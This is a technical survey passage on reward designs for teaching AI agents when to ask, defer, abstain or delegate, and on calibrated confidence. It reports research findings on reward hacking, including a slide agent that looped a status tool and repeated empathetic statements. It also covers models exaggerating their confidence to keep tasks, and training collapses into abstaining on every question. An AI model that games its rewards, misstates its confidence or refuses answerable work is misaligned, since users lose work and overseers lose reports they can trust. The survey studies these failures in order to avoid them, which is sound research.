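Elfeki and colleagues trained a model with a reward for seeking help, whereas the rewards described so far are for handing over an answer. Their benchmark withholds details from coding and database tasks. Each question that targets a withheld detail earns 0.3, and each irrelevant or repeated question loses 0.1. At the end, the agent also earns the share of the withheld details that it asked about. An agent that resolves all four withheld details in a task with four questions earns 4 × 0.3 + 1 = 2.2. The reward doesn't depend on completing the task, so an agent that asks nothing and guesses everything correctly earns 0.

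This reward strongly favors asking. In a task with four gaps, a question that finds a new one earns 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55, and a useless one loses 0.1. Asking therefore raises the expected reward whenever a question has more than about a 15% chance of finding a new gap. An agent that finds all four gaps but also asks twelve useless questions still earns 1. Elfeki and colleagues chose the uneven amounts to encourage the agent to explore different questions. Some good questions also lose points by mistake, because the language model that judges them recognizes only 91% of the valid ones.

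In *HiL-Bench*, a summary on Scale AI's blog, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report training Qwen3 32B separately on database and coding tasks, in each case using 120 tasks for training and 30 others for testing. Ask-F1, the benchmark's combined measure of relevant questions and resolved gaps, rose by 28 points on database tasks and 17 on coding tasks. The model also completed more tasks of both kinds. This is good evidence that the questions were useful, because the reward did not depend on completing the task. However, the test sets are small, so a single task changes the success rate by more than three points.

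Every task in the benchmark has gaps, so the model never trained on a task that needed no questions. The deduction of 0.1 would discourage questions on complete tasks only if training included such tasks. Elfeki and colleagues report no test of the trained model on complete tasks, so it is unclear whether the model learned when to ask or only learned to ask more and better questions. CollabLLM asked clarifying questions about clear passages, which shows that unnecessary questions are a real risk.

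The method also depends on a list of every gap. Annotators recorded the gaps and their answers, and each task went through five or six rounds of human review. Ordinary work has no such list, so a trainer would need another way to judge whether a question was useful.

### Paying for delegation, then withdrawing the payment

The clearest use of a payment to encourage exploration comes from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), its technical report on the model of that name, describes how the model learned to act as an orchestrator that creates sub-agents and runs them in parallel. The reward is:

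reward = λ₁ × parallel work + λ₂ × finished subtasks + task result

The first term rewards creating sub-agents. Moonshot added it to prevent "serial collapse", in which the orchestrator settles into doing everything itself. On its own, this term would also reward creating many sub-agents without dividing the work sensibly, which the report calls "spurious parallelism". The second term therefore rewards the share of assigned subtasks that the sub-agents finish. An orchestrator could presumably still score well on both terms by handing out trivial subtasks.

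The weights λ₁ and λ₂ fall to zero during training, so by the end only the task result counts. According to Kimi's launch announcement for the model, the reward encourages parallel work early on and gradually shifts towards success. Suppose the orchestrator scores 0.6 by working alone and only 0.4 by delegating clumsily. An early bonus of 0.3 makes delegating the better choice. If practice raises the result of delegating to 0.7, the orchestrator will keep delegating without the bonus. If practice doesn't help, delegating scores less than working alone once the bonus falls below 0.2, and training should undo the habit.

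Moonshot also limited the number of "critical steps" in each task, which are the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the longest-running sub-agent at each stage. If the orchestrator takes one step and then runs three sub-agents for 10, 12 and 30 steps, the total is 31, not 53. Splitting the 30-step job between two sub-agents would reduce the total, but adding sub-agents for the shorter jobs would not. Moonshot trained the orchestrator on tasks that a single agent could hardly finish within its limits, such as searching many independent sources.

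On searches of this kind, the sub-agents raised the model's F1 score from 72.8% to 79.0% and made it up to 4.5 times faster. These figures compare a group of agents with one agent. They don't isolate the effect of the reward for handing off tasks, since the limit on critical steps and the choice of tasks also encouraged parallel work.

Kimi K2.5's reward encourages the model to delegate, not to choose a better-suited party. The sub-agents are fixed copies of the model from earlier in its training, and most of the benefit comes from having them work in parallel. The orchestrator gets practice in dividing up work, but the reward gives it no reason to learn when a subtask should go to a database, a stronger model or a person.

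### When the payment is wrong for the receiver

The main objection to a fixed reward for handing off is that it doesn't depend on how good the receiver is. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and any hand-off 0.5. An agent with a 0.4 chance of success earns more on average by handing off. If the receiver's chance is only 0.2, handing off a hundred such tasks cuts the expected number of successes from 40 to 20 while raising the agent's expected reward from 40 to 50. Any charge for the receiver's help adds to the loss.

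The same payment can also cause under-deferral. The table assumes a deduction of 0.2 for using help, so the true value of a hand-off is q − 0.2.

| Agent's chance, p | Receiver's chance, q | True value of handing off | Choice under a payment of 0.5 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.7 | Hand off | Hand off |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | Hand off | Attempt |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | Attempt | Hand off |

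The payment is right for every p only if it equals q − c. A designer who knows the receiver well can set it to that amount, and *Knowing When to Quit* interprets its reward for stopping this way. Stating a confidence target lets the operator do the same after training.

Neither helps when the receiver is good at some tasks and bad at others. Suppose a receiver that charges nothing has a 0.9 chance of answering a legal question correctly and a 0.1 chance for a medical one, and the two kinds are equally common. Its average is 0.5, so a reward of 0.5 for each hand-off seems fair. An agent with a 0.4 chance on both kinds would then hand off everything and get half the answers right. If it handed off only the legal questions, 65% of the answers would be right. To teach the agent to do that, the reward for each hand-off would have to depend on how well the receiver did on that question, as it does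 when the reward is based on the joint result.

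## Training for honest confidence and leaving the hand-off to a fixed rule

The right payment for handing off changes whenever the receiver or its price does. The third approach avoids this by rewarding the agent during training for accurately stating its chance of success. A fixed rule outside the agent then compares that number with a threshold, q − c, and decides who does the task. If the price of help rises, the operator lowers the threshold without retraining the agent.

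Shaikh prefers this design to training an agent to make the choice directly. Besides being flexible about prices, it gives people a number they can inspect, such as a 22% chance of being right, whatever the rule decides. The agent can also improve its estimates from every attempt, since each one shows whether it succeeded.

### Selective prediction

Chow's rule for classifiers that may reject an input is an early version of this design. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the rule for two labels and a rejection cost of 0.2. The classifier answers "positive" if that label's probability is above 0.8, "negative" if it is below 0.2, and otherwise rejects the input. It gives the same answer at 0.88 as at 0.96, so with a fixed threshold, probabilities need to be accurate only near that threshold. An operator who expects costs to change needs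 accurate probabilities over a wider range.

Research on selective prediction studies the trade-off that such a threshold creates. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes it in terms of coverage, the share of cases the classifier answers, and selective risk, its average loss on those cases, which here is its error rate. In the example below, an agent has stated its confidence in five answers. The last two columns of each row show the result if the agent answers that row's question and all those above it.

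| Question | Stated confidence | Agent's answer | Coverage | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | Right | 20% | 0% |
| B | 0.90 | Right | 40% | 0% |
| C | 0.75 | Wrong | 60% | 33% |
| D | 0.60 | Right | 80% | 25% |
| E | 0.30 | Wrong | 100% | 40% |

*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways for an operator to choose a point on this curve. One is to cap the error rate and answer as many cases as possible. With a cap of 10%, the agent answers A and B. The other is to set a minimum coverage and minimize the error rate. If the agent must answer at least four questions, its lowest possible error rate is 25%. Chow's rule instead sets a penalty for each rejection. With a penalty of 0.2, the agent answers A and B and rejects the rest, for a total loss of 0.6. Answering everything would result in a loss of 2.

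The curve depends only on the order of the confidences. If the agent had stated 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.95, the last two columns would be the same, but Chow's threshold of 0.8 would let it answer all five questions. A rule based on penalties for errors and hand-offs needs confidences that match the agent's real chances of being right. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow's analysis assumes known probabilities, and cites work by Fumera and colleagues in which the rule did poorly when the probability estimates contained significant errors.

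### Scores that favor the true probability

A proper scoring rule is a way of scoring stated probabilities under which the true probability gets the best score on average. The best-known example is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated confidence, r, and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. If the agent's true chance is p, its average penalty is:

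p × (1 − r)² + (1 − p) × r² = (r − p)² + p × (1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on r, so the average penalty is lowest when r equals p. With p = 0.6, the average penalty is 0.24 for stating 0.6, 0.33 for stating 0.9 and 0.40 for stating 1.

Without squaring, the penalty would be the plain difference between r and the result, and its average would be p + r × (1 − 2p). For any p above 0.5, this average falls as r rises, so an agent with a 60% chance of being right would get the lowest average penalty by claiming certainty.

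### Rewarding correctness and honesty together

A reward for honesty alone has an obvious loophole. An agent that deliberately answers wrongly and states zero confidence has a perfect Brier score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close it by adding the usual point for a correct answer. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR):

reward = correctness − (r − correctness)²

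An answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99 if right and loses 0.81 if wrong. At 50% confidence, it earns 0.75 if right and loses 0.25 if wrong. If p is the probability that the answer is right and r is the confidence the agent states, the average reward is p² − (r − p)². When the agent states its confidence honestly, r equals p and the average reward is p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. The agent therefore gains nothing by giving a worse answer that it can be surer about.

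This depends on the balance between the two parts. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 3B with several versions of the reward. The table shows the model's accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with some source passages removed.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
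| Correctness minus the Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled penalty, an honest attempt earns p × (2p − 1) on average, which is negative when p is below 0.5. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, so giving up earns more reward on hard questions. Tan and colleagues found responses such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The same reward cut accuracy to almost zero on one set of mathematics problems but barely changed it on another, so a designer who tested only on the second set could miss the fault.

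Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to the confidence targets of Kalai and colleagues, under which a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t), and an abstention earns 0. If the agent answers whenever its stated confidence is above the target, averaging its scores over many targets produces a proper scoring rule. RLCR's reward is the average that gives each target t a weight of 2 × (1 − t), so it prepares an agent for all thresholds at once. For example, a right answer at 50% confidence earns the point for every target below 0.5, so its reward is 0.75, the total weight of those targets.

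### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, after removing none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs from each. They measured calibration error by sorting answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaging the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. The "other tasks" are six question sets that the model had not trained on.

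| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, with a second model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one point and nearly eliminated the calibration error. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues prompted the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards to analyze its uncertainty, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

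A low calibration error doesn't guarantee good hand-offs, however. A model that gave every answer a confidence of 62% would also have had almost no calibration error on HotpotQA, yet a rule could not have used those scores to pick out the tasks worth handing off. RLCR has been better at teaching models their average reliability than at teaching them which answers to doubt. Its average Brier penalty on HotpotQA was 0.21, compared with about 0.24 for the model that always gave 62%. RLCR's model gave a right answer more confidence than a wrong one about 69% of the time, where chance is 50%. In a separate experiment on mathematics, RLCR matched the second-model approach on calibration error, at 0.10, but was worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, at 67% against 78%.

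*RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and also uses the confidence that a model expresses during its reasoning.

### Why the rule sits outside the agent

A model that knows its chance of success could in principle apply the threshold itself. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* that models act on their confidence. They first measured GPT-4o's confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the probabilities it gave to the options, then asked the same questions again and let it abstain. Its confidence predicted abstention far better than question difficulty did. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%, although nobody had given it a threshold.

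To test for cause and effect, the researchers altered the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B. They computed the average difference in activity between questions it had answered with high and low confidence, then added or subtracted this difference while it worked on new questions. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions when they lowered its confidence and on 7.0% when they raised it.

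But models follow a stated threshold only loosely. In the last part of the study, Kumaran and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to answer if its confidence was above a given level and otherwise to ask another model for advice. With a confidence of 80%, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%. But according to the statistical model they fitted to its choices, it was as likely to ask as to answer at a threshold of about 46%. A few lines of code outside GPT-4o would have applied the threshold exactly.

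The agent's own choice is also easy to sway. Saxena and Upadhyay (2026), in *Nudgeability*, let nine models reason about a question and then inserted one sentence, either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer". The models then chose between answering and calling a tool. The median difference in tool use between the two sentences was 20.6 percentage points. Only 42% of the changed decisions suited the model's ability to answer without the tool, two points more than random changes would have. This shows that the models rarely checked such a statement against their ability before acting on it. It doesn't show that the models' own confidence is worthless, because the researchers inserted the sentences regardless of whether they were true.

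### Handing off single steps

*ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) applies a rule of this kind inside an agent that takes many actions. A small model reasons about the situation and proposes an action. The system then measures how improbable the words of that action were, on average, under the small model's predictions. If this uncertainty is above a threshold, a large model reasons from scratch and its action replaces the proposal.

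Piatrashyn and colleagues ran the small model alone on 100 practice episodes and chose the threshold that would have called the large model about five times per episode. This is the fixed-coverage method from selective prediction, applied to steps. They did not derive the threshold from prices or train the small model to be honest about its confidence. Uncertainty about the action predicted wrong steps better than uncertainty about the reasoning before it. On 2,411 steps that GPT-5.2 had judged right or wrong, the chosen measure ranked a wrong step as more uncertain than a right one 68% of the time when applied to actions and 62% when applied to reasoning.

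They tested the system on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and MiniGrid, in which the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The table gives success rates with Qwen3-80B as the small model and GPT-5.2 as the large one.

| System | ALFWorld | MiniGrid | Total cost, ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 68.3% | 85.5% | $9.22 |
| Hand off random steps | 77.0% | 93.0% | $14.15 |
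| Hand off uncertain steps | 80.8% | 95.0% | $16.25 |
| Large model alone | 78.3% | 99.0% | $45.21 |

On ALFWorld, the combined system did as well as the large model at about a third of the cost, while handing off roughly 15% of steps. On MiniGrid, it closed only about 70% of the gap between the small and large models. Handing off steps at random achieved most of the improvement in both cases, so much of the benefit came from using the large model occasionally rather than from choosing when to use it. Many of the ALFWorld hand-offs came late, after the small model had gone wrong and become steadily less certain. Late hand-offs cost more because the large model has to read the whole history, and earlier ones might have prevented the mistakes.

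### Handing off partway through an answer

Deciding when to give up on an attempt is an optimal-stopping problem, a type of problem in which waiting brings more information but costs something. Shaikh applies this theory to a small model that produces an answer step by step. A running estimate of p starts at the model's usual success rate and changes with each step, according to signs such as how uncertain the model is about its next word. At each step, there are three costs to compare:

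finish alone = cost of the remaining steps + (1 − p) × cost of an error

hand off now = cost of the hand-off + (1 − q) × cost of an error

wait = cost of one step + expected cost of the best choice after it

The simple rule compares only the first two. In Shaikh's simulation, an answer takes 40 steps, and the penalties are 0.002 per step, 0.15 per hand-off and 1 per error. The small model succeeds on 60% of tasks and the receiver on 90%. After the first step, the simple rule's threshold is 0.9 − 0.15 + 39 × 0.002 = 0.828. The estimate of p starts at 0.6 and rose above the threshold after that step on only 38% of tasks, so the simple rule handed off the other 62% immediately.

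The optimal rule also counts the value of waiting, because another step uses few resources and may show that the small model is doing well. Working backwards from the last step gives thresholds between 0.02 and 0.08 until the end, where the threshold rises to 0.75. This rule handed off 40% of tasks and reached 96.0% accuracy, compared with 68% and 93.4% for the simple rule.

Shaikh also proves a limit on the harm from poor estimates. With the simple threshold, the extra cost per decision is at most the cost of an error times the average gap between the estimated and true p. If an error costs $5 and the estimates are off by 0.1 on average, the extra cost per decision is at most 50 cents. Estimates are worst for failures that look like successes. When Shaikh made 30% of the simulated failures look this way, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the system handed off fewer tasks even though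 it needed more help.

A test with real models used 257 short programming tasks and let a 1.5-billion-parameter model hand off to a 7-billion-parameter one. The smaller model alone solved 62.3% of the tasks, and the larger one alone solved 80.9%. Handing off as soon as the estimate fell below 0.5 solved 74.7%, with hand-offs on 37% of tasks. Handing off the same share at random would have solved about 69%. The two models together wrote slightly fewer tokens than the smaller model would have written alone, because the system abandoned failing answers early. But this count weights tokens from both models equally, although the larger model uses more compute for each one. The test used a constant threshold, so the evidence for the optimal schedule comes only from the simulation.

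### When the receiver's skill varies

The decision to hand off depends on q as well as p, so a rule that looks only at the agent's confidence implicitly treats q as constant, even if that confidence is honest. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) prove in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* that such a rule can be optimal if the receiver is equally reliable on every case. More generally, it works if the receiver's advantage is largest on the cases where the agent is least confident.

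A fixed rule based on the agent's confidence can fail when the receiver is a specialist. An agent that is equally unsure about legal and medical questions would hand off both kinds, even to a receiver that is good only at the legal ones. Confidence is also a poor guide on tasks that neither party can do, since the agent hands them off without improving the result. In Shaikh's programming test, the larger model failed on 43 of the 97 tasks that defeated the smaller one.

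The remedy is to estimate q as well. Jitkrittum and colleagues leave both models unchanged and train a small additional model to predict how much more likely the receiver is to be right. The rule defers when this difference exceeds the penalty for deferring, which is the optimal rule from learning to defer. It did significantly better than confidence alone when the receiver was a specialist or the labels were unreliable. The operator needs records of the receiver's results, but can still switch receivers without changing the agent.

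### Unfamiliar tasks

Confidence that is accurate on the training tasks can be wrong elsewhere. RLCR's calibration error rose from 0.03 on HotpotQA to 0.21 on the other tasks. An agent that reports 80% confidence but is right 59% of the time will keep tasks that a threshold of 0.7 should have sent to the receiver. Damani and colleagues also found that on unfamiliar questions the model often gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right.

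Honesty training still did better than the alternatives tested, and the ordinary reward raised the error slightly, from 0.40 to 0.46. In a version trained on mathematics, showing the model 500 worked examples of uncertainty analysis before RLCR training lowered its error on other tasks from 0.25 to 0.18, but accuracy on those tasks fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

Because the rule is separate, an operator can also correct the agent's confidence numbers without changing the agent. A sample of checked answers from the new kind of task can show the operator that answers given 80% confidence are right only 59% of the time there, and the operator can adjust for it. Fumera and colleagues proposed a related correction for Chow's rule, with different thresholds for different classes. Both corrections need checked answers from the new kind of task, which may be scarce when the agent first encounters it.

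### When the agent gains from the rule's decision

A proper scoring rule makes honest reporting the best strategy only if the report doesn't affect the agent's reward in any other way. Suppose a developer uses RLCR's reward but grades only the tasks the agent keeps and gives 0 for the rest. The rule hands off any task on which the agent reports confidence below 0.7, and the agent's true chance of success is 0.6. If it reports 0.6, the task is handed off and the agent earns 0. If it reports 0.7, it keeps the task and earns 0.36 − 0.01 = 0.35 on average, so training would teach it to exaggerate its confidence.

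In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) analyze an agent with a permanent interest of this kind. For each task, the agent reports high or low confidence, and a user either gives it the task for a fee or does the work herself, which costs more but always succeeds. The agent earns the fee even if it fails, so only the risk to its reputation discourages it from exaggerating. They prove that consistent honesty is not an equilibrium, where neither side could gain by changing its behavior. If the user believed every report, she would attribute a failure to bad luck, and the agent could safely exaggerate. An agent may also understate its confidence, because the user learns nothing about its ability from a task she does herself.

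They then put a language model in the agent's position and told the model its true chance of success. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. By their calculation, the user lost 68% of what she could have gained by giving tasks to an honest agent. Even if she understood how the agent exaggerated, 71% of that loss would remain, because she could no longer tell from its reports which tasks it was likely to complete.

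A developer has more control than this user because the developer sets the reward. In the example with the threshold of 0.7, the developer can solve the problem by grading the agent's own answer whether or not the rule hands the task off. Reporting 0.6 then earns 0.36 and reporting 0.7 earns 0.35, so honest reporting again earns the most. This is practical in training, where a checker can grade every answer, but usually not after release.

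Another solution is to reward the agent with the user's payoff from acting on its forecast. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) shows that this payoff is a proper scoring rule. For hand-offs, it is the joint result minus the price of help, which is also the first approach's reward. This reward makes honesty optimal but doesn't require precision, because forecasts of 0.71 and 0.99 lead to the same decision when the threshold is 0.7.

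*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) suggests adding a small proper score to this payoff, kept smaller than the difference in value between the best action and the next best. If attempting a task is worth 0.6 and handing it off is worth 0.7, a score that can change the reward by less than 0.1 rewards precision without making it more rewarding to attempt the task. Close to the threshold, the difference shrinks towards zero, so no fixed score is small enough, but a wrong choice there loses very little value.

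## Does the agent end up handing off too often, or never?

Training has driven agents to both extremes, and two faults can cause this. One is reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward without doing what the designer wanted. For example, if every hand-off earns a reward, the agent may hand off work just to collect it. The other fault is that the agent settles on one behavior before it has tried the others often enough to learn when they are better. This can happen even when an agent that hands off selectively would earn the most reward.

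### Collecting payments without doing the task

*Learning to Present* (Kumar and Arunachalam, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to make slide presentations using 14 tools. Each tool call earned a reward equal to the resulting change in the presentation's quality score, plus 0.01 if the tool ran successfully. One tool, review_deck, only reports on the slides made so far, and it counts as a success even when there are none. After 1,000 training steps, the model called this tool on all 35 turns, making no slides and collecting a reward of 35 × 0.01 = 0.35.

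An ordinary finished presentation earned about twice as much reward as this loop, because the changes in quality add up to the final quality score, which averaged 0.72 after 200 training steps. But calls that make slides can fail, and in training a failed call lost a full point. The 0.01 gave the safest tool a small positive reward, and the model stopped trying the others. The average training reward rose throughout, from about −0.95 in the first 50 steps to about −0.11 after 400, while the quality of the presentations fell to zero by step 300. Kumar and Arunachalam recommend penalizing tools that only report a status, or reducing their reward with each use.

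An agent can collect rewards for questions in a similar way. Under the reward that Elfeki and colleagues used, an agent that finds all four of a task's missing details with sixteen questions gets 1.0, while an agent that asks one good question and stops gets 0.55. The reward therefore favors the agent that asks far more questions, even though both have the same Ask-F1 on the benchmark, 40%. Each useless question still lowers the reward by 0.1, so asking them is never the best strategy. In practice, training raised both the share of questions that were relevant and the share of missing details that were found.

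*Doctor-R1* (2025) describes a model that learned to question patients. Its designers worried that it would repeat safe questions to collect rewards. Early in training, it instead kept repeating empathetic statements, which raised its empathy score but gave little information. The designers added penalties that can override the other scores, and read about 50 high-scoring conversations a day to look for new ways the model was exploiting the scoring.

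Another option is to reward questions for the information they bring in. *InfoPO* (2026) measures this by how much the user's reply changes what the agent is likely to do next. The paper identifies a possible loophole, "open-question reward hacking", in which the agent asks something like "Could you tell me more?" A long reply to such a question may change the agent's next action considerably without supplying the missing detail.

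Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, avoid this by comparing each reply with the correct answer. Their method, CIGAsk, uses a frozen copy of the model to measure how much the reply raises the probability of that answer. If the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the question earns 0.3 × log(0.6 / 0.2), or about 0.33. A reply that leaves the probability unchanged earns nothing. A separate bonus depends on whether the question's label in the training data is "ambiguous" or "clear":

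| User's question | Agent asks | Agent doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions about financial tables and removed each part of the reward in turn. The last column is the F1 score of the final answers.

| Reward, in addition to answer quality | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |
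| Payment for information | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| Bonus for asking at the right time | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| Both | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

The model learned to ask clarifying questions from the bonus, and the reward for information made those questions more useful. But only about 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous, so for every thousand dataset questions, adding the bonus to the reward for information produces about 112 more useful clarifying questions and about 188 more needless ones. The model still asks too often if users find a needless question nearly as bad as a wrong answer. The method also needs someone to label every training question as ambiguous or clear.

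A separate reward for handing off can lead an agent to neglect the task if it is easier to earn than the reward for a correct answer. Suppose a correct answer and a hand-off each earn 1 point. Handing off carelessly always earns the hand-off point but never produces a correct answer. Working carefully alone succeeds 90% of the time, so it earns only 0.9 points on average. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) analyze a simple model of such choices in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, in which neither reward has priority. They prove that GRPO, with its random variation averaged out, ends up always choosing the behavior with the more reliable reward, wherever it starts.

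The experiments used side rewards for short answers and fast programs rather than for hand-offs. Reducing the weight of the side reward only delayed the collapse, but giving the reward only for correct answers worked. On mathematics problems with a reward for brevity, Qwen3-4B trained this way found a correct answer within four tries 58.1% of the time, compared with 22.0% when the two rewards were added together. A reward for hand-offs could have the same condition. This would stop careless hand-offs that fail, but an agent could still earn the reward by handing off easy tasks that it would have solved alone.

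### Sound rewards that still collapsed

The reward that Gul and colleagues used has no such loophole. A correct answer earns less if the agent made searches it could have avoided, and the best policy searches only when searching is worthwhile. Yet in many of their training runs, the agent ended up behaving the same way on every question.

In one experiment, researchers replaced the search tool with a helper that always gave the correct answer. The best policy was still to ask selectively, because answering a known question from memory avoids the discount for asking. But when they trained the model with three different discounts on each of three sets of questions, it was asking for help on every question within 50 training steps in every run.

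Suppose the model can answer 26% of questions from memory, and a correct answer after asking earns 0.5 if another attempt succeeded from memory and 1 otherwise. Always answering from memory earns 0.26 on average, while always asking earns at least 0.5. A model that can't yet identify the questions it can answer from memory therefore scores higher by always asking. Once every attempt in a group asks, the discount has no effect. Gul and colleagues conclude that the ordinary search tool's mistakes had helped the model learn to be selective about asking.

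The opposite collapse occurred with the ordinary search tool when the discounts were harsher and there was no warm start (preliminary training on examples with varied numbers of searches). Each cell gives accuracy and the average number of searches per question.

| Discount | Warm start | Natural Questions | HotPotQA | 2Wiki |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | No | 58.9%, 1.00 | 44.8%, 0.81 | 39.6%, 1.57 |
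| Mild | Yes | 59.8%, 1.00 | 55.4%, 1.14 | 46.0%, 1.60 |
| Exponential | No | 57.6%, 1.00 | 41.5%, 0.71 | 9.7%, 0 |
| Exponential | Yes | 54.4%, 0.65 | 53.8%, 1.07 | 44.3%, 1.53 |
| Strict | No | 52.4%, 0.49 | 27.0%, 0 | 10.4%, 0 |
| Strict | Yes | 56.4%, 0.64 | 53.3%, 1.10 | 46.2%, 1.64 |

(The exponential discount halves the reward for each extra search on Natural Questions and takes off a fifth on the other two sets.)

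Three of the nine runs without a warm start ended with a model that never searched, all on datasets whose questions often need several searches. An untrained model probably fails at these questions often, so searching seldom earns a reward, and when a lucky answer from memory is correct, the discount reduces the reward for the searches that worked. On Natural Questions, where one search is usually enough, the model still searched about half the time even under the strict discount.

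Gul and colleagues also tried the three-valued reward from TruthRL. Within 25 steps, the model abstained on every question in all three sets. If an operator passes abstentions to a receiver, this model would over-defer by handing off every question. Gul and colleagues' grader accepted only exact matches, which Wei and colleagues had already found to cause near-total abstention with this reward. Exact matching can't be the whole explanation, though, because *KARL* reports the same collapse with a language model as the grader.

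### The abstention trap

*KARL* traces the collapse to the way GRPO compares answers within a group. Early in training, many questions are too hard for the model, so a group of eight attempts might contain seven wrong answers and one abstention. Each wrong answer earns −1 and the abstention earns 0. The group's average reward is −0.875, with a standard deviation of about 0.33, so the abstention has an advantage of about +2.65 and each wrong answer has an advantage of about −0.38.

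Training then makes abstaining more common, and later groups change as follows:

| Wrong answers | Abstentions | Advantage of a wrong answer | Advantage of an abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | −0.38 | +2.65 |
| 4 | 4 | −1.00 | +1.00 |
| 1 | 7 | −2.65 | +0.38 |
| 0 | 8 | – | 0 |

When a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, abstaining scores above average as long as it earns more than a wrong answer. Once all eight attempts abstain, every advantage is zero and the model stops learning from the question. *KARL* examined the groups that affect how often a model abstains, for two models and two sets of questions, and found that groups with only wrong answers and abstentions were the most common.

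For the questions in these groups, abstaining is the right choice at that moment, but the model could have improved. When Llama-3.1-8B trained with a plain right-or-wrong reward, its accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 38.7% to 56.3%. A model that learns early to abstain gets little practice at answering and misses much of this improvement. The problem was worst with small batches. With 64 questions per batch, the three-valued reward soon led to 100% abstention, while batches of 128 and 256 led to an early drop in accuracy.

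The habit also spreads to questions the model can already answer. *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains this mathematically for a simplified model in which the same few parameters control the decision to answer every question. Suppose the model has a 90% chance of being right on 30% of the questions and a 20% chance on the rest. If a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1, answering everything earns 0.3 × 0.8 − 0.7 × 0.6 = −0.18 on average. Abstaining on everything earns 0, and answering only the easier questions earns 0.24. Answering selectively is best, but a general reluctance to answer is simpler to learn and raises the average from −0.18 to 0. The training curve therefore shows improvement while the model stops answering. Che and colleagues prove that the model would learn the selective policy if each question had its own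 parameter.

Developers often add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, but it may not stop the model from handing off every task. If P is the chance that the model answers, the reward's push toward handing off and the penalty's pull back toward answering both contain the factor P × (1 − P). This factor is 0.25 when P is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when P is 0.01, so the pull is weak once the model has almost stopped answering. A penalty that measures the drift in the opposite direction would preserve some answers, because it grows without limit as P approaches zero.

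Che and colleagues then tested real language models. Within ten training steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter model stopped answering questions it could still solve. A 7-billion-parameter model eventually began to answer again, which their theory predicts can happen after a long delay, but they ran this test only once. Their proofs don't cover ordinary language models, in which the same parameters determine both whether the model answers and what it says.

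*CIGPO* (2026) recorded a similar deadlock in an agent that reads evidence over several turns. By step 200 of ordinary GRPO training, every attempt broke the required format and received the same penalty of −2, so every advantage was zero and the model could not recover.

### KARL's remedy

*KARL* changes the reward for abstaining depending on whether any attempt at the same question is right. If at least one is right, right answers earn 1, and both wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If none is right, abstentions earn 1 and wrong answers earn −1.

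This reward alone would still favor abstaining in the groups that cause the trap, so training has two stages. In the first stage, half of the questions use the new reward, and the other half use a plain reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Under the plain reward, seven wrong answers and one abstention all earn 0, so the group has no effect on training. This gives the model time to improve its answers, while the questions with the new reward keep it from forgetting how to abstain. The second stage uses the new reward for every question, which turns persistent errors into abstentions.

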